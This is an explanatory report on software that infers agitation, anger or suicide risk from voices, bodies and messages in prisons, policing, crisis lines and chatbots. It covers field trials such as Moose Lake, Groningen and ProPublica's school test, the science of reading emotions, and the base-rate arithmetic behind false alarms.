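# Automated Detection of Agitation and Distress in Policing, Prisons and Crisis Response

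## How systems that detect agitation and respond to it work

Police forces, prisons, jails, crisis lines and chatbot companies use software that infers from a person's voice, movements, pulse or words that they are angry, frightened or suicidal, and then triggers a response. Much of this software is designed to detect agitation, a state of high arousal with restlessness, anger or fear, which may or may not lead to violence or self-harm. Responses range from a change in street lighting to a visit from the police. An attempt to change or manage someone's emotional state is called an affective intervention when software triggers or guides it.

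Moose Lake, a medium-security prison in Minnesota, tried one such system. The prison holds about a thousand men in a former treatment centre whose layout left many corners that cameras did not cover. *Optimizing Video Surveillance in Correctional Settings* (Peterson, Shukla and colleagues, 2024) describes how staff put microphones in the bathrooms and showers of one housing unit. Officers and prisoners had identified these rooms as places where violence happened, and federal rules against prison rape limit the use of cameras there.

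Suppose a man shouts in the shower. A microphone picks up the sound, and software checks it for qualities associated with anger, fear or verbal aggression. If it finds enough of them, an alert appears on a monitor at the officers' viewing station. An officer can then look at camera views from in or around the washroom, work out what caused the noise and decide whether anyone should go. Early on, a sneeze or the public address system sometimes set off an alert. Even after staff had adjusted the settings, none of the 184 alerts they logged over about five months came from a fight or other aggression. The alert also covered the camera views on that monitor, so officers could not easily follow the people involved from one camera to the next until they had dealt with the alert.

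The prisoners also adapted. Staff told the researchers that fights had moved from the washrooms to janitors' closets. But the same programme had installed new cameras as well as the microphones, so it is hard to know which caused the change.

### The five-step loop

Without the prison, what remains is a loop of five steps: signal, score, threshold, response, and the person's reaction, which becomes the next signal.

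*Methodology*, Kao and Gillum's account of a test for the news organisation ProPublica, describes how one device for detecting aggression gets from sound to an alert. Louroe, a microphone maker, sells the device for schools, hospitals and prisons, with software from Sound Intelligence. Dozens of times a second, the software turns incoming sound into numbers that describe its qualities. It leaves out loudness because that depends on how far away the speaker is. A classifier then gives each slice of sound a score between 0 and 1. Sound Intelligence trained the classifier on slices that the company had labelled as aggressive or not. The part of a system that turns a signal into a score is the detector, and the threshold is the score above which the system raises an alert. On this device, the score must also stay high for long enough.

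A prison can adjust the threshold after installation, but not which kinds of sound score high, because training has already fixed those. It can therefore make the device less likely to raise an alarm, but it cannot lower the score of a particular cough that is harmless.

The response to an alert depends on how the system is configured. Axis' *Solution overview*, the manual for a comparable product, describes how an installer can set a detected scream or shout to start a video recording, play a spoken message, switch on a strobe siren or raise an alarm on an operator's screen. The installer can also require two conditions at once, such as a shout and a person in view of the camera. Detection works the same way whichever response the installer picks, but the person detected may face anything from a silent recording to a flashing light.

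The person then reacts. A man who sees an officer arrive may quieten down or shout louder, and the microphone picks up the change. He may also take his quarrel out of the microphone's range. Laboratory tests mostly miss these reactions. Kao and Gillum fed recorded voices into the device, which is a reasonable way to examine a score and a threshold but cannot show how a person reacts when a guard walks in. They say that they did not study the device in real operation.

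### Families of system

The same loop turns up in settings that otherwise have little in common.

| System | Signal | What the software infers | Usual response | Who is watched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggression microphones | Pitch and roughness of voices | Anger, fear, verbal aggression | Alert to staff, who check | Prisoners, pupils, patients |
| Cameras and cell sensors | Movement, body heat, sometimes the face | A fight, self-harm, a fall, an emotion | Alert to officers | People in cells or public places |
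| Wristbands | Pulse, blood oxygen, skin temperature | A medical emergency, "stress" | Alert to nurses and officers | People in jail, often those in withdrawal or on suicide watch |
| Crisis-message classifiers | Words of the opening messages | Imminent risk of suicide | Place at the front of the queue | People who text a crisis line |
| Chatbot distress detection | The conversation | Serious risk of self-harm | Prompt to the user, human review, possible notice to a contact | Chatbot users |
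| Police speech review | Body-camera sound and video | Professionalism, respect | Report to a supervisor | Police officers |

The scoring can be simple. Crisis Text Line, an American service that answers people in crisis by text message, began in 2013 with a list of 50 words, including "die" and "suicide". Any of these words in the opening messages sent the texter to the top of the queue. According to the service's *Embracing AI to Save Lives*, a message such as "I'm not suicidal, just depressed" was enough to put someone there. The service later switched to machine learning to order the queue by estimated urgency.

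Wristbands have spread quickly in American jails. More than 60 jurisdictions have used technology from one company, 4Sight Labs, according to The Marshall Project's *Can a Biometric Bracelet Stop People From Dying Behind Bars?* (2025).

The public evidence on cell sensors is thinner, and some of it is advertising. Corrections1's *The future of cell monitoring is hands-off and high-tech* is sponsored content about Cell-Guardian, a box on the cell wall or ceiling that combines radar, a thermal camera and an ordinary camera. The company's chief executive says its AI can detect fighting or a prisoner hitting his own head. But the same article says the product is optimised for single-occupant cells and that the ability to detect movement suggesting a fight is still being developed. The only jailer it quotes, in Kentucky, values the fall alerts and heat signatures.

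Software that reviews police speech monitors the officer, who holds the power in an encounter, rather than the person the officer is dealing with. It is relevant here because de-escalation, the use of words and actions to calm an encounter and avoid force, consists largely of talking. The response comes much later than in the other systems, as feedback from a supervisor after the encounter is over. Truleo, a commercial system, analyzes automated transcripts of body-camera recordings. Michigan Public (2024) reports that the police chief of Alameda, California, read one of its assessments aloud to a reporter. The assessment credited an officer with a "high degree of professionalism" at a traffic stop and noted that the officer had quickly explained the reason for the stop.

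TrustStat, a newer system, analyses the video as well as the words and rates officers on neutrality, participation, trust and respect. *Multi-Modal Analysis of Body-Worn Camera Recordings* (2026), a study that the system's developer took part in, compared it with 66 human raters on ten videos from Dallas. The software's median rating was 89.49, and the medians of the three groups of raters ran from 90.5 to 93.0, with no statistically significant difference. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because ten videos are few and similar medians do not establish that the software and the raters agreed about any particular encounter. In *Putting Police Body-Worn Camera Footage to Work* (2025), Heydari, Isaacs and colleagues reviewed Truleo from a civil liberties standpoint. They see real promise in such tools and want independent tests of the supposed benefits and democratic authorisation for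 their use.

### How much a response imposes

The possible responses, roughly from least to most intrusive for the person, are changing light or tone, advising staff, reordering a queue, sending help, sending police, and restricting the person or using force.

The mildest example comes from Stratumseind, a street of bars in the Dutch city of Eindhoven. *DE-ESCALATE*, a project at the city's technical university (TU/e), aimed to defuse aggression with changing light in a nightlife area and a psychiatric facility. Indre Kalinauskaite, a doctoral student, spent several nights a week on the street during two six-month field studies. She found that slightly warmer, redder light improved the atmosphere that observers reported. The effect was subtle, and she concedes in *Atmospheric lighting for Stratumseind*, an article in the university magazine Cursor, that the evidence is not conclusive. The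 change is gentle because a passer-by might never notice it, but that also makes it hard to object to.

Professional Security, a trade magazine, describes a dashboard on the same street that draws on cameras, microphones and social media. When it shows an incident, the control room can adjust the lighting or take the heavier step of sending more police. A system's place on the scale therefore depends on how the operator responds to an alert, and the same detector can be used at both ends.

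Advice to staff, like the alert at Moose Lake, places little burden on anyone until somebody acts on it. Reordering a queue is unusual because the burden falls on other people, who wait longer so that the texter who moves up can get an answer sooner.

Some systems respond by sending help, which can mean anything from notifying someone the user has chosen to calling emergency services. OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, has a fairly cautious version. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* explains that a user can name one adult in advance, who has to accept the role. If automated monitoring finds signs of a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that the company may notify this contact and suggests ways to start the conversation. A small team of trained people then reviews the case before any notice goes out. Crisis Text Line's response can go further. Its *Detecting Crisis*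 describes a case from December 2017 in which someone wrote that they had just taken an overdose. The algorithm put the message at the top of the queue, a counsellor replied within 20 seconds, and emergency services located the texter within an hour. But once a crisis line calls emergency services, the texter may have little say in whether paramedics or police officers come to the door, which for some people matters most.

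In an extreme proposal, *Technological Incarceration and the End of the Prison Crisis*, the legal scholars Bagaric, Hunter and Wolf (2018) argue that the United States could close more than 95% of its prisons and confine offenders with technology instead. Each offender would have to wear an ankle bracelet that reports their location and sensors that let computers monitor them remotely for "unlawful or suspicious activity". If they tried to leave their permitted area or commit another crime, a remotely controlled conducted energy device, similar to a Taser, would immobilise them. Conventional prison would remain for people who had committed capital or equivalent offences and for those who tried to escape from technological incarceration.

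The three scholars defend their proposal by comparing it with prison. Imprisoning more than two million people costs the country about $80 billion a year, and they consider their alternative both cheaper and morally better. Someone facing prison might well agree. The problem is how the system moves from a crossed threshold to a response. At Moose Lake, an officer could look at a camera and see that the supposed threat was a sneeze. With a remote weapon, someone has to check from a distance and within moments, and a mistake means an electric shock to a person who did nothing.

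The difficulty of detection also depends on what the sensors are supposed to find. A location tracker can record an attempt to leave a permitted area, but "suspicious activity" is vaguer. In *Prison Abolition*, Bagaric, Hunter and Svilar (2021) put forward a later version of the plan that would halt potentially harmful acts "before they occur". Such a system has to infer what somebody is about to do, which is much harder than noticing that they have crossed a boundary.

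### States, events and bodily emergencies

Much of the confusion about these products comes from failing to distinguish three kinds of target: mental states such as anger, events such as fights, and bodily emergencies such as a failing pulse.

These systems differ in how their output can be checked. Scoring a detector requires ground truth, a record or judgement of what really happened. Video can usually confirm a fight, and a nurse can check a failing pulse. The only evidence of anger is the person's own account, which they may have reason to distort, and the impressions of onlookers. Kalinauskaite faced a version of this problem in Eindhoven, where counts of specific behaviours and visitor questionnaires failed to capture the atmosphere of the street. A fixed list of subjective questions, answered on the spot by trained observers, worked better. Their answers did at least point to the hour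 when most trouble occurred, around one in the morning.

An emotional state such as anger and an event such as a shout or an assault can also each occur without the other. Many angry people never hit anyone, and Kao and Gillum found that anger expressed quietly, without strain in the voice, did not trigger the Louroe detector. Louroe promises in its product sheet, *Audio Analytics Suite*, to detect rising aggression, anger or fear so that staff can prevent physical aggression, as though one reliably led to the other. Axis is more careful. It treats a shout in its manual as loud speech, notes that people shout to get noticed as well as in anger, and has its software label only the sound.

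Wristbands mix targets differently, combining physical emergencies with states that are partly mental. WYSU (2026) reported that the system in an Ohio jail alerted staff to a man's low heart rate three days after the bracelets came into use. A nurse could confirm that kind of emergency on the spot. But Allegheny County's *ACJ Partners with 4Sight Labs to Provide OverWatch Technology* (2026), a jail announcement, lists "stress levels" alongside heart rate and blood oxygen, and stress is at least partly a mental state. The Pittsburgh jail puts the device on people under suicide precautions. A falling pulse may reveal that someone has already harmed themselves, which could save a life, but it doesn't show what they intend to do tomorrow. Even an accurate alert achieves nothing if nobody in the jail is free to respond, as Dorchester (2024) points out in *Wristwatched*, an analysis for the privacy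 group EPIC.

### Measures of accuracy

Once the target is clear, a few numbers describe how well a detector finds it. For example, a washroom might have 10 fights and 1,000 noisy but harmless moments in a year, and a detector might raise an alert for 8 of the fights and 50 of the harmless moments.

Sensitivity is the share of real incidents that the detector catches, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that wrongly set it off, here 50 out of 1,000, or 5%. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct. The detector produced 58 alerts in the year and 8 were correct, so its precision is about 14%, and an officer who answers every alert will find a fight roughly one time in seven. A brochure that quotes only the sensitivity would be accurate, but an officer could learn very little from it about how often alerts are correct.

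Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose the prison raises it, and the detector now catches 5 fights and sounds for only 10 harmless moments. Precision rises to 33%, but sensitivity falls to 50%. (The "sensitivity" setting on a device is a different thing, and turning it down raises the threshold.) The better threshold depends on how staff respond to an alarm, since a needless glance at a camera takes a few seconds, while a needless use of force may injure someone.

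Operators' own logs often contain enough information to calculate a system's precision but not its sensitivity. At Moose Lake, every logged alert was false, so the precision was zero. The sensitivity could not be calculated from the log because it omits fights that set off no alert.

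## What signals can show about a mental state, and why rare events produce false alarms

An alert about a shout can prevent an assault only if four inferences hold. The sound has to come from a person in high bodily arousal, with a fast pulse, tense muscles and quick breathing. The arousal has to come from anger, say, rather than fear or pain. The person has to intend to hurt someone, and then has to try. If each inference is right 80% of the time when the earlier ones are right, all four are right only about 40% of the time.

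Not every system needs the whole chain. Axis' software only identifies shouting, and whoever answers the alert interprets it. A wristband that reports a failing pulse doesn't require any inference about anger. A developer could also skip the middle links by training a detector on recordings made just before real fights. But fights are rare, so such recordings are scarce, and the detector might learn the echo of one washroom rather than signs of a coming fight.

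### From signal to arousal

This first link is fairly strong for the voice, and the psychologist Klaus Scherer's component process theory explains why. As *Enjoying Sad Music* summarises it, an emotion begins when someone evaluates an event as relevant to their major concerns, and it involves synchronised changes in most or all of five components: the evaluation itself, bodily symptoms, an urge to act, expression in the face and voice, and the feeling. A microphone picks up only the expression, and a wristband measures only the bodily symptoms.

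A man who expects to be attacked tenses his muscles, including those he speaks with, so his voice changes whether he wants it to or not. Scherer calls this a push effect. *The Production and Perception of Emotionally Expressive Walking Sounds* contrasts it with pull effects, the expressive habits that people learn from their culture. Because of pull effects, a prisoner may shout for an audience while his pulse hardly changes, or keep his voice level while his heart pounds.

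*Path Models of Vocal Emotion Communication* (Bänziger, Hosoya and Scherer, 2015) analysed 304 recordings of German- and French-speaking actors. The actors portrayed anger, fear, happiness and sadness, each at high and low arousal. They spoke nonsense sentences, so listeners could not infer the emotion from the words. Arousal was central to what listeners inferred, but some combinations of vocal cues also carried information about the particular emotion.

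That is good evidence that voices can convey arousal, but detecting it with a prison microphone is harder. The actors were trying to convey a feeling, which prisoners often are not. The researchers also compared each recording with others of the same speaker, because people differ so much in pitch. A washroom microphone has no such baseline for a man who is shouting. The researchers also considered loudness an important cue, which the Louroe device does not use.

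Many things other than emotion can produce the same signals. Press-ups in a cell raise the pulse. Withdrawal from alcohol or opioids can cause sweating and a racing heart, and some people who wear the wristbands are in withdrawal. *The Challenge of "Defining" Emotions* points out that a faster heartbeat, a flushed face or a grimace can occur without an emotion, and that a person can have an emotion without any of these signs. A deaf person who cannot hear their own voice well may speak loudly or at an unusual pitch while calm.

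### From arousal to a particular emotion

Hot anger, panic and elation all involve high arousal, so a detector that measures arousal well may still fail to distinguish between an attacker, his victim and a sports fan whose team has just scored. Confusing anger with fear is a minor fault if the system is only meant to find agitation, which covers both, but the officer who responds still has to work out whom to protect.

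Body sensors do not solve this problem. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reports that statistical summaries of hundreds of experiments found no specific set of bodily changes that reliably accompanies anger. Skin conductance, a measure of sweating, can rise, fall or stay the same when people are angry, and it also rises with other emotions. So the "stress levels" that the Pittsburgh jail lists among its wristband readings can at best indicate arousal.

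The most heated scientific dispute is over whether faces reveal emotions. Barrett and colleagues examined what they call the common view, that a scowl reveals anger, a smile happiness and so on, against four criteria. Angry people should usually scowl (reliability), and people who are not angry should rarely scowl (specificity). Both patterns should recur across studies and populations (generalisability), and there should be evidence that the people in the studies really were angry (validity). Reliability here is much the same as a detector's sensitivity, and low specificity means a high false positive rate.

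In a meta-analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants, people showed the facial expression commonly associated with an emotion in 22% of emotional episodes on average, and in no more than 35% for any single emotion. That is more often than chance, but a detector that relied on scowls would miss most angry people. The overall false positive rate cannot be calculated from these studies because most did not report how often the expression appeared without the emotion. People also scowl when they are confused or concentrating.

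Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, came to a similar conclusion. The average co-occurrence between an emotion and its full predicted expression was 0.13, or 0.23 with partial expressions included. The average correlation between the intensity of the emotion and that of the expression was 0.30.

*Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), a reply to their paper, draws the opposite conclusion from the same data. The association is up to 1.5 times as large as the average effect in social psychology, and the reply argues that a more complete set of studies would have made it larger still. The two papers largely agree on the numbers but differ on what to compare them with. A correlation of 0.30 is respectable for a psychology experiment, but it means that the expression accounts for about 9% of the variation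 in the reported emotion, which is very little information for deciding whether to send an officer into a cell.

Other defenders think the critics tested the wrong theory. In *Mapping the Passions*, printed alongside the 2019 review, Alan Cowen and three colleagues argued that people have dozens of emotions, which blend into one another and show in the body and voice as well as the face. A test of six stock expressions therefore does not establish how much a face can reveal. Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues (2019) also do without stock expressions. In *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference*, they describe how single facial movements may follow from single evaluations of an event. If they do, detectors built to recognize whole expressions are measuring the wrong thing.

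The defenders have since produced a much larger test. Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024), in *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, collected 45,231 webcam recordings of people watching short, evocative videos and reporting what they felt. When the researchers averaged the faces of everyone who had watched a video, they could predict the average feeling well, with correlations of 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan. Predictions from individual reactions were only modestly accurate. The instructions also told participants to use their faces expressively, because some people in the pilot had said that they held their reactions back. (Several of the researchers, Cowen included, work at Hume AI, a company that develops emotion-reading software.)

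This is impressive evidence that faces carry information about feelings. But a camera in a cell records only one face, and the person being filmed may have good reasons to hide what they feel. The defenders' best evidence supports the critics on this point.

Evidence is also weakest for the emotions that matter most in prisons. Reisenzein, Studtmann and Horstmann (2013) found a close link between amusement and smiling in several laboratory studies, but very limited evidence on anger, fear and sadness. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* reported that actors who posed for detailed scenarios portrayed fear, happiness and surprise with moderate reliability, but no other emotion, including anger. Jealousy, a familiar motive for violence, appears to have no facial expression that identifies it, according to *A multi-level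 framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions*.

*Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* (2026), a review, concluded that culture affects deliberate expressions more than spontaneous ones, for which the evidence largely supports universality. Reading a face is a separate skill, and *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* found little sign that people in one Tanzanian society perceive emotions in faces in the supposedly universal way. Autism can also affect how a feeling shows on the face, so an autistic person may look blank or hostile to an officer, or to software trained on other people's faces.

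### What multimodal models change

Multimodal language models have an advantage over older software because they can process images, sound and text together. Barrett and colleagues allow that facial movements might be diagnostic if researchers measured them together with the body, the situation and the person's history. A model that can process what people say in an argument and detect who is backing away has much more evidence than one that detects only a scowl. In a 2017 contest, 38 algorithms had to identify facial muscle movements in everyday photographs, and accuracy fell below 83%. Computer vision has presumably improved since then, but it still cannot detect a feeling that does not show on the face.

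It is hard to tell from the usual tests how well these models recognise real emotions. *Toward Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Generation with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists MME-Emotion, a benchmark of 6,500 questions drawn from collections including IEMOCAP, which consists of acted conversations, and MELD, which consists of television dialogue. A high score on such material shows that a model can identify emotions in performances, but not that it can pick out the one frightened man on a noisy prison landing.

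*MultiEmo-Bench* (2026) improves on some earlier tests. It covers 11 models, including GPT-5.1 and a preview of Gemini 3 Flash, and scores them on the mixture of emotions in an image as well as the dominant one. But the emotion an image conveys may not be what the person in it feels.

Joking is a useful hard case because the words and the voice convey different emotions. A man may say "I'll kill you" while laughing with a friend. *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (2026) tests models on such conflicts and notes that earlier work rarely measured how much the words alone reveal the emotion. When the words do reveal it, a model can score well from the transcript and ignore the voice. Such a model could raise an alert about the joke and miss a threat made in polite words.

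### From emotion to intention, and from intention to act

Software that correctly detects a man's anger still hasn't shown what he intends to do. He may want to hit someone, or he may want a phone call, his medication or to be left alone. A frightened man may shout to keep others away, and a man in pain may shout to bring a nurse. European law nevertheless puts inferred emotions and inferred intentions under one definition.

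Some researchers have tried to infer intentions from the face. *Microexpressions Differentiate Truths From Lies About Future Malicious Intent* reports that fleeting expressions in a laboratory screening interview separated honest participants from those who lied about what they were going to do. Two experts coded the faces, agreeing on fear 96% of the time and on anger 70%, and the researchers used only the codes on which both agreed. The study tested planned deception in an interview, where every participant had to answer questions about the future. When a quarrel flares up in a corridor, nobody is asking such questions, and the person may not have formed an intention yet.

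People also do not always act on their intentions. They may calm down, lose their chance or let a friend talk them out of it. Some acts come without any of the earlier signals. Someone who has planned an assault for a week may walk up quietly, and someone who has decided on suicide may seem calm. Such cases lower a detector's sensitivity, even if its microphone is good.

### Why rare events produce false alarms

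Even a detector that handles the whole chain well will raise mostly false alerts if the event is rare enough. The reason is arithmetic.

Take N cases, of which a share b are real incidents. This share is the base rate. A detector with sensitivity s catches N × b × s of the incidents. The other N × (1 − b) cases are harmless, and at a false positive rate of f they produce N × (1 − b) × f false alerts. Dividing the true alerts by all the alerts gives the precision, and N cancels out:

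precision = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

Suppose a detector monitors 1,000 time windows, only one of which contains a real incident. If its sensitivity is 90% and its false positive rate is 5%, it raises on average 0.9 true alerts and 999 × 0.05, or about 50, false ones. Its precision is therefore 0.9 / 50.85, or about 1.8%. The table shows the effect of changing one figure at a time.

| Change | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
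|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 50 | 1.8% |
| Sensitivity rises to 100% | 1 | 50 | 2.0% |
| False positive rate falls to 1% | 0.9 | 10 | 8.3% |
| False positive rate falls to 0.1% | 0.9 | 1 | 47% |
| 20 incidents in 1,000 windows | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| 100 incidents in 1,000 windows | 90 | 45 | 67% |

Perfect sensitivity hardly helps, because it affects one window, while the false positive rate applies to the other 999.

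If each window lasts a minute, the 1,000 windows cover almost 17 hours and staff get about three false alerts an hour. One incident every 17 hours would also be a very high rate of violence for a single unit. With one incident a month, the same detector's precision would be about 0.04%. Real devices should do somewhat better, since they can merge a run of noisy minutes into one alarm.

A supplier can also make the false positive rate look small by counting thousands of silent periods at night as harmless cases. Officers need to know the number of false alerts per day, which is harder to understate.

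Research on suicide prediction shows the same arithmetic with real data. In *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) combined 53 studies, most of which used health records to predict suicide or hospital-treated self-harm. Pooled sensitivities ranged from 45% to 82%, and false positive rates from 5% to 9%. For an algorithm whose sensitivity is ten times its false positive rate, slightly better than the pooled results, the researchers calculated a precision of 0.1% for suicide within a year in the general population, where the base rate is 0.01%; 17% for suicide among people who have left hospital after self-harm, where it is 2%; and 66% for repeated self-harm in that group, where it is 16%.

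High precision may reflect the choice of group more than the quality of the algorithm. One of the 53 studies, of 600 American children in emergency departments, achieved a precision of 90%, but 47% of the children in its sample had harmed themselves. In a group where only 2% had harmed themselves, the same sensitivity and false positive rate would give a precision of about 18%. *Machine learning strategies for predicting pediatric suicidal behaviors*, a Brazilian study, reports a precision of 34% for suicide attempts despite a false positive rate of 24%, which is possible only because attempts were common among the children it tested.

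Watching a higher-risk group therefore helps, but it helps less when staff need to predict self-harm over the next few weeks rather than the next year. Spittal and colleagues note that 6.5% of people harm themselves within a year of leaving a psychiatric hospital, but only 2.1% do so within four weeks. Over four weeks, even an algorithm twice as discriminating as the one above would have a precision of 30%.

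### When a low precision is still worth having

A precision of 1.8% means about 55 false alerts for every true one. Whether that is acceptable depends on the consequences of false alerts and misses. If an officer only has to glance at a screen for 30 seconds, 55 false alerts take up less than half an hour, which is little time for finding one man who has stopped breathing. But if each alert sends armed police to someone's home, they will wrongly visit and frighten about 55 households for every correct visit. The ACLU of Massachusetts warns of a worse outcome, in which a body camera wrongly alerts an officer that someone is hostile and so contributes to a needless shooting.

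A quick second check before anyone leaves the office can also protect people from the heavier response. If that check catches 95% of the real incidents that reach it and wrongly passes 5% of the harmless ones, precision rises from 1.8% to about 25%. This works only if the second check makes different mistakes from the first. An officer who has just read the word "aggression" on a monitor may see aggression in the video. The officer may also look less carefully after fifty false alerts, even if each one takes little time to check.

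Spittal and colleagues discuss a similar argument for suicide prediction. They cite a simulation in which a programme of contact and follow-up was cost-effective if the test used to select people had a sensitivity of at least 17% and a false positive rate of 5%. For cognitive behavioural therapy, the minimum sensitivity was 36%. They respond that a test with a sensitivity below 50% misses more cases than it finds, and that many of the people it misses could also have benefited. They would rather give everyone who comes to hospital after self-harm a proper assessment and care based on their needs.

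Their answer is persuasive where a hospital can do that. The missed cases are a reason not to deny care to people with low scores, but staff can still offer extra help to people with high ones. When more people are waiting than there are staff to answer them, a score with low precision only has to be a better way to set priorities than order of arrival.

### How a response distorts the measurements

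These calculations assume that someone can count true and false alerts correctly, but responding to an alert changes what happens next. Suppose an officer reaches two angry men early and talks them down. That is the outcome the prison wanted, but the alert looks false because there is no fight to record.

The effect can be large. Imagine a detector that raises 60 alerts in a year, 10 of them shortly before a fight would have broken out. Its true precision is 17%. If officers calm 8 of those 10 situations, the log contains 2 fights and 58 apparently false alerts, and the recorded precision is 3%. The better the officers are at de-escalation, the worse the detector looks. The opposite temptation is to count every quiet outcome as a fight prevented, which would make it impossible for any detector to fail. (Calming can hardly explain the sneezes at Moose Lake.)

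One remedy is to run the detector for a few weeks before it goes live, storing its scores without sending alerts, and then compare the scores with what happened. This takes no protection away from the people being watched, since they had no alerts before. Once the system is in use, switching off alerts is harder to justify, particularly if a missed case could be fatal.

Responses can also make a false alert look true. Suppose a man is singing loudly in his cell when an alert brings three officers to the door. They order him to face the wall, and he swears at them and pushes one. The log now shows an aggressive incident a minute after the alert, so the detector appears to have predicted it. A strobe siren or a recorded warning could have the same effect on someone who is already frightened. Reviewers can guard against this by judging each alert only on what happened before anyone responded,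 but few people would think to separate what happened before and after the response in an ordinary incident report. Provocation raises the recorded precision and calming lowers it, so reviewers cannot tell from the log alone whether the figure is too high or too low.

The only record of a state such as anger is somebody's opinion, so, as Barrett and colleagues point out, what researchers call accuracy is often only agreement. *Faking It Isn't Making It* (Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo, 2025) separates three questions that studies of faces tend to mix up: what people's faces do when they feel something, whether observers correctly infer the feeling, and how observers respond to a face whether or not the feeling is real. Posed photographs can answer only the last question, because they show no real feeling for observers to identify. Yet four sources of mostly posed pictures supplied two-thirds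 of the facial perception studies published between 2000 and 2020.

If ten experienced officers would all have gone to look, an alert that sent one of them was reasonable. But their agreement doesn't show that the alert was correct, because the software and the people judging it can make the same mistake. If the people who label the training recordings mistake a deaf man's loud voice for anger, the detector learns to do the same. An officer who also makes that mistake when writing up the alert will record it as correct.

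## How accurately detectors hear aggression or predict it from the body

The developers of Sound Intelligence's aggression detector, the software in the Louroe microphone, tried an early version on the streets of Groningen, in the Netherlands, and reported in 2007 that only two false alarms remained after tuning. Journalists tried a later version on American high school students in 2019 and counted hundreds of false alarms in about two hours. By then, according to ProPublica's *The Unproven, Invasive Surveillance Technology Schools Are Using to Monitor Students* (2019), hundreds of schools, health care facilities, banks, shops and prisons were using it. Before tuning, the developers' device had also raised mostly false alarms, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

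### How the software scores a voice

When someone speaks calmly, their vocal folds open and close at a steady rate. That rate sets the pitch of the voice, and the vibration also produces overtones at exact multiples of the pitch. On a spectrogram, which plots the energy at each frequency over time, the pitch and its overtones appear as bright, evenly spaced bands that fade at higher frequencies.

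When someone shouts, the vocal folds vibrate faster, so the pitch rises and the bands move further apart. The folds also close more abruptly, which puts more energy into the high frequencies. If the speaker strains hard enough, the vibration becomes irregular and the bands blur into something closer to noise, which listeners hear as roughness.

Kao and Gillum found that sounds with a high pitch, strong high frequencies and distortion tended to trigger the device. One boy's shout had the first two, but its bands stayed distinct and it did not set off an alarm. When the same boy screamed, the bands blurred and the alarm went off. Human listeners also found only the scream convincingly aggressive. (Sound Intelligence's exact measurements are not public, so Kao and Gillum calculated five similar ones themselves.)

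In the journalists' test, the score had to stay above the threshold for half a second before the alarm went off. This should screen out a single bang or a sharp word, but a coughing fit can easily last that long.

The score leaves out loudness because loudness depends heavily on distance from the microphone. In the open air, sound drops by about six decibels each time the distance doubles, so a scream from eight metres away arrives about 12 decibels quieter than the same scream from two metres. Pitch and roughness change much less with distance. If loudness counted, two friends chatting under the microphone might score higher than a man screaming at the far end of the corridor. A designer could correct for distance, but a single microphone has no simple way to measure it.

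The device scores only sounds that rise far enough above the background noise, so a distant scream in a noisy hall may never reach the classifier. Kao and Gillum set the required margin at 10 decibels on Sound Intelligence's advice, although earlier guidance had recommended 5.

A more strained voice does not always get a higher score. One girl's shriek was among the highest-pitched and most distorted sounds in the test, yet it scored zero for most of its length. Sound Intelligence suggested that the device may not process the highest frequencies, or that shrieks resemble the baby cries the company had labelled as non-aggressive in training. If the second explanation is right, training the software to ignore crying babies also made it miss some terrified people.

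### The Groningen street trial

*Verbal aggression detection in complex social environments* (van Hengel and Andringa, 2007) presents the developers' own evidence. They placed microphones at 11 locations in the inner city of Groningen, in what ProPublica calls a pub district. An 18-day pilot produced 96 detections, only two of them essential. The ten-week main phase produced 1,400 detections, which the researchers then used to tune the system.

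| | Needed action | Aggressive, but no action needed | False | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 7 | 34 | 1,359 | 3% |
| After tuning | 7 | 22 | 2 | 94% |

The precision figures count every aggressive sound as a correct detection. If only incidents that needed action are counted as correct, tuning raised precision from 0.5% to 23%. It also cut detections from 20 a day to about three a week, which a control room could easily handle.

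The researchers scored the tuned settings on the same recordings they had used to tune them, which weakens the result. They knew which seven incidents the system had to keep and which 1,359 false alarms it had to eliminate. Some of the improvement surely reflects a real difference between aggressive shouts and other street noise, but the rest may reflect sounds particular to those ten weeks, such as one bar's regular singers or a certain scooter. Tuning on the first five weeks and scoring on the last five would have separated the two effects.

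Seven incidents are also very few. Even on fresh recordings, a detector that catches only 65% of incidents would catch all seven about one time in twenty. Like the log at Moose Lake, the recordings omit any fight that didn't set off the detector. The researchers compared the detections with police reports, which helps, but police reports also miss some fights outside pubs.

The study describes its results as "so impressive" that several Dutch police departments, the Dutch railway company and two prisons considered the device indispensable. This is evidence that customers were satisfied, but the study does not report the device's precision on recordings the developers had not tuned it for, which a buyer would want to know.

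### The ProPublica test

Kao and Gillum recorded 40 students aged 15 to 18 at schools in Queens, New York, and Westport, Connecticut, through a matching microphone in the ceiling. Groups of students played games such as Pictionary for about two hours, and nobody was aggressive or pretended to be. The detector triggered 565 times. Screams and shouts accounted for 402 of these, loud discussion for 75, laughter for 43, and cheering, some of it when pizza arrived, for 42.

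In real use, staff would have received fewer messages, because the device sends only one when several alarms come close together. Kao and Gillum also warn against treating the rate as typical, since teenagers shouting out guesses are a hard test, though a prison dayroom during a televised football match might be just as hard.

In a second test, pairs of students acted out fear, frustration and anger from comic strips, sang, and tried to scream aggressively. The laughs and coughs were spontaneous.

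| Sound | Clips | Set off the detector | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive scream or shout | 65 | 30 | 46% |
| Other scream or shout | 50 | 17 | 34% |
| Cough | 11 | 4 | 36% |
| Laugh | 54 | 16 | 30% |
| Singing | 16 | 3 | 19% |

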